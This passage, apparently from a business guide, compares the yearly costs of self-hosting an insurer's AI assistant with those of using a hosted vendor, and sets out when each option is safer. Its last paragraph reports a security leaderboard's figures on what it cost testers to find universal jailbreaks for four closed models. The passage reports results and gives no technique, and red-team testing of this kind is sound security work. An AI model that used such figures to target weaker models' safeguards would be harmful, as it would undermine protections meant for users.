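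| Yearly cost | Self-hosting | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | $363,000 | – |
| Vendor's fee | – | $128,000 |
| Engineers (two, or one) | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| Tester | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Reviewers, day and night | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Half a privacy lawyer | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Total | $1,128,000 | $803,000 |

Self-hosting costs about 3.1 cents a request here, and the hosted model costs 2.2 cents. Reviewers are the largest cost of both options, because a vendor won't respond to the insurer's suicidal customers or investigate fraud against it. Self-hosting would be cheaper if the hosted vendor charged five times as much. The two options would also cost the same at about 350,000 requests a day, provided that the same six processors could handle the load. A small broker with 1,000 requests a day would have most of the same fixed costs and could pay about $3 a request.

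A hosted service is usually the safer choice for a firm that has no staff on call at night, has nobody to follow security news, or would need weeks to change a filter. It is also safer for an assistant that strangers can use without logging in, since a vendor has seen far more abuse than the firm has. An insurer has a better case for self-hosting if customers' data must stay on its own machines, or if a vendor's filter keeps blocking people who report assaults. It then needs staff to cover nights, follow security news and change filters quickly, as well as the hardware.

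The choice of vendor still matters. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that tests AI security, compares four closed models. The nonprofit's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. An insurer that moves to a hosted service for safety should ask for results like these and then put the service through the same launch tests as its own model.
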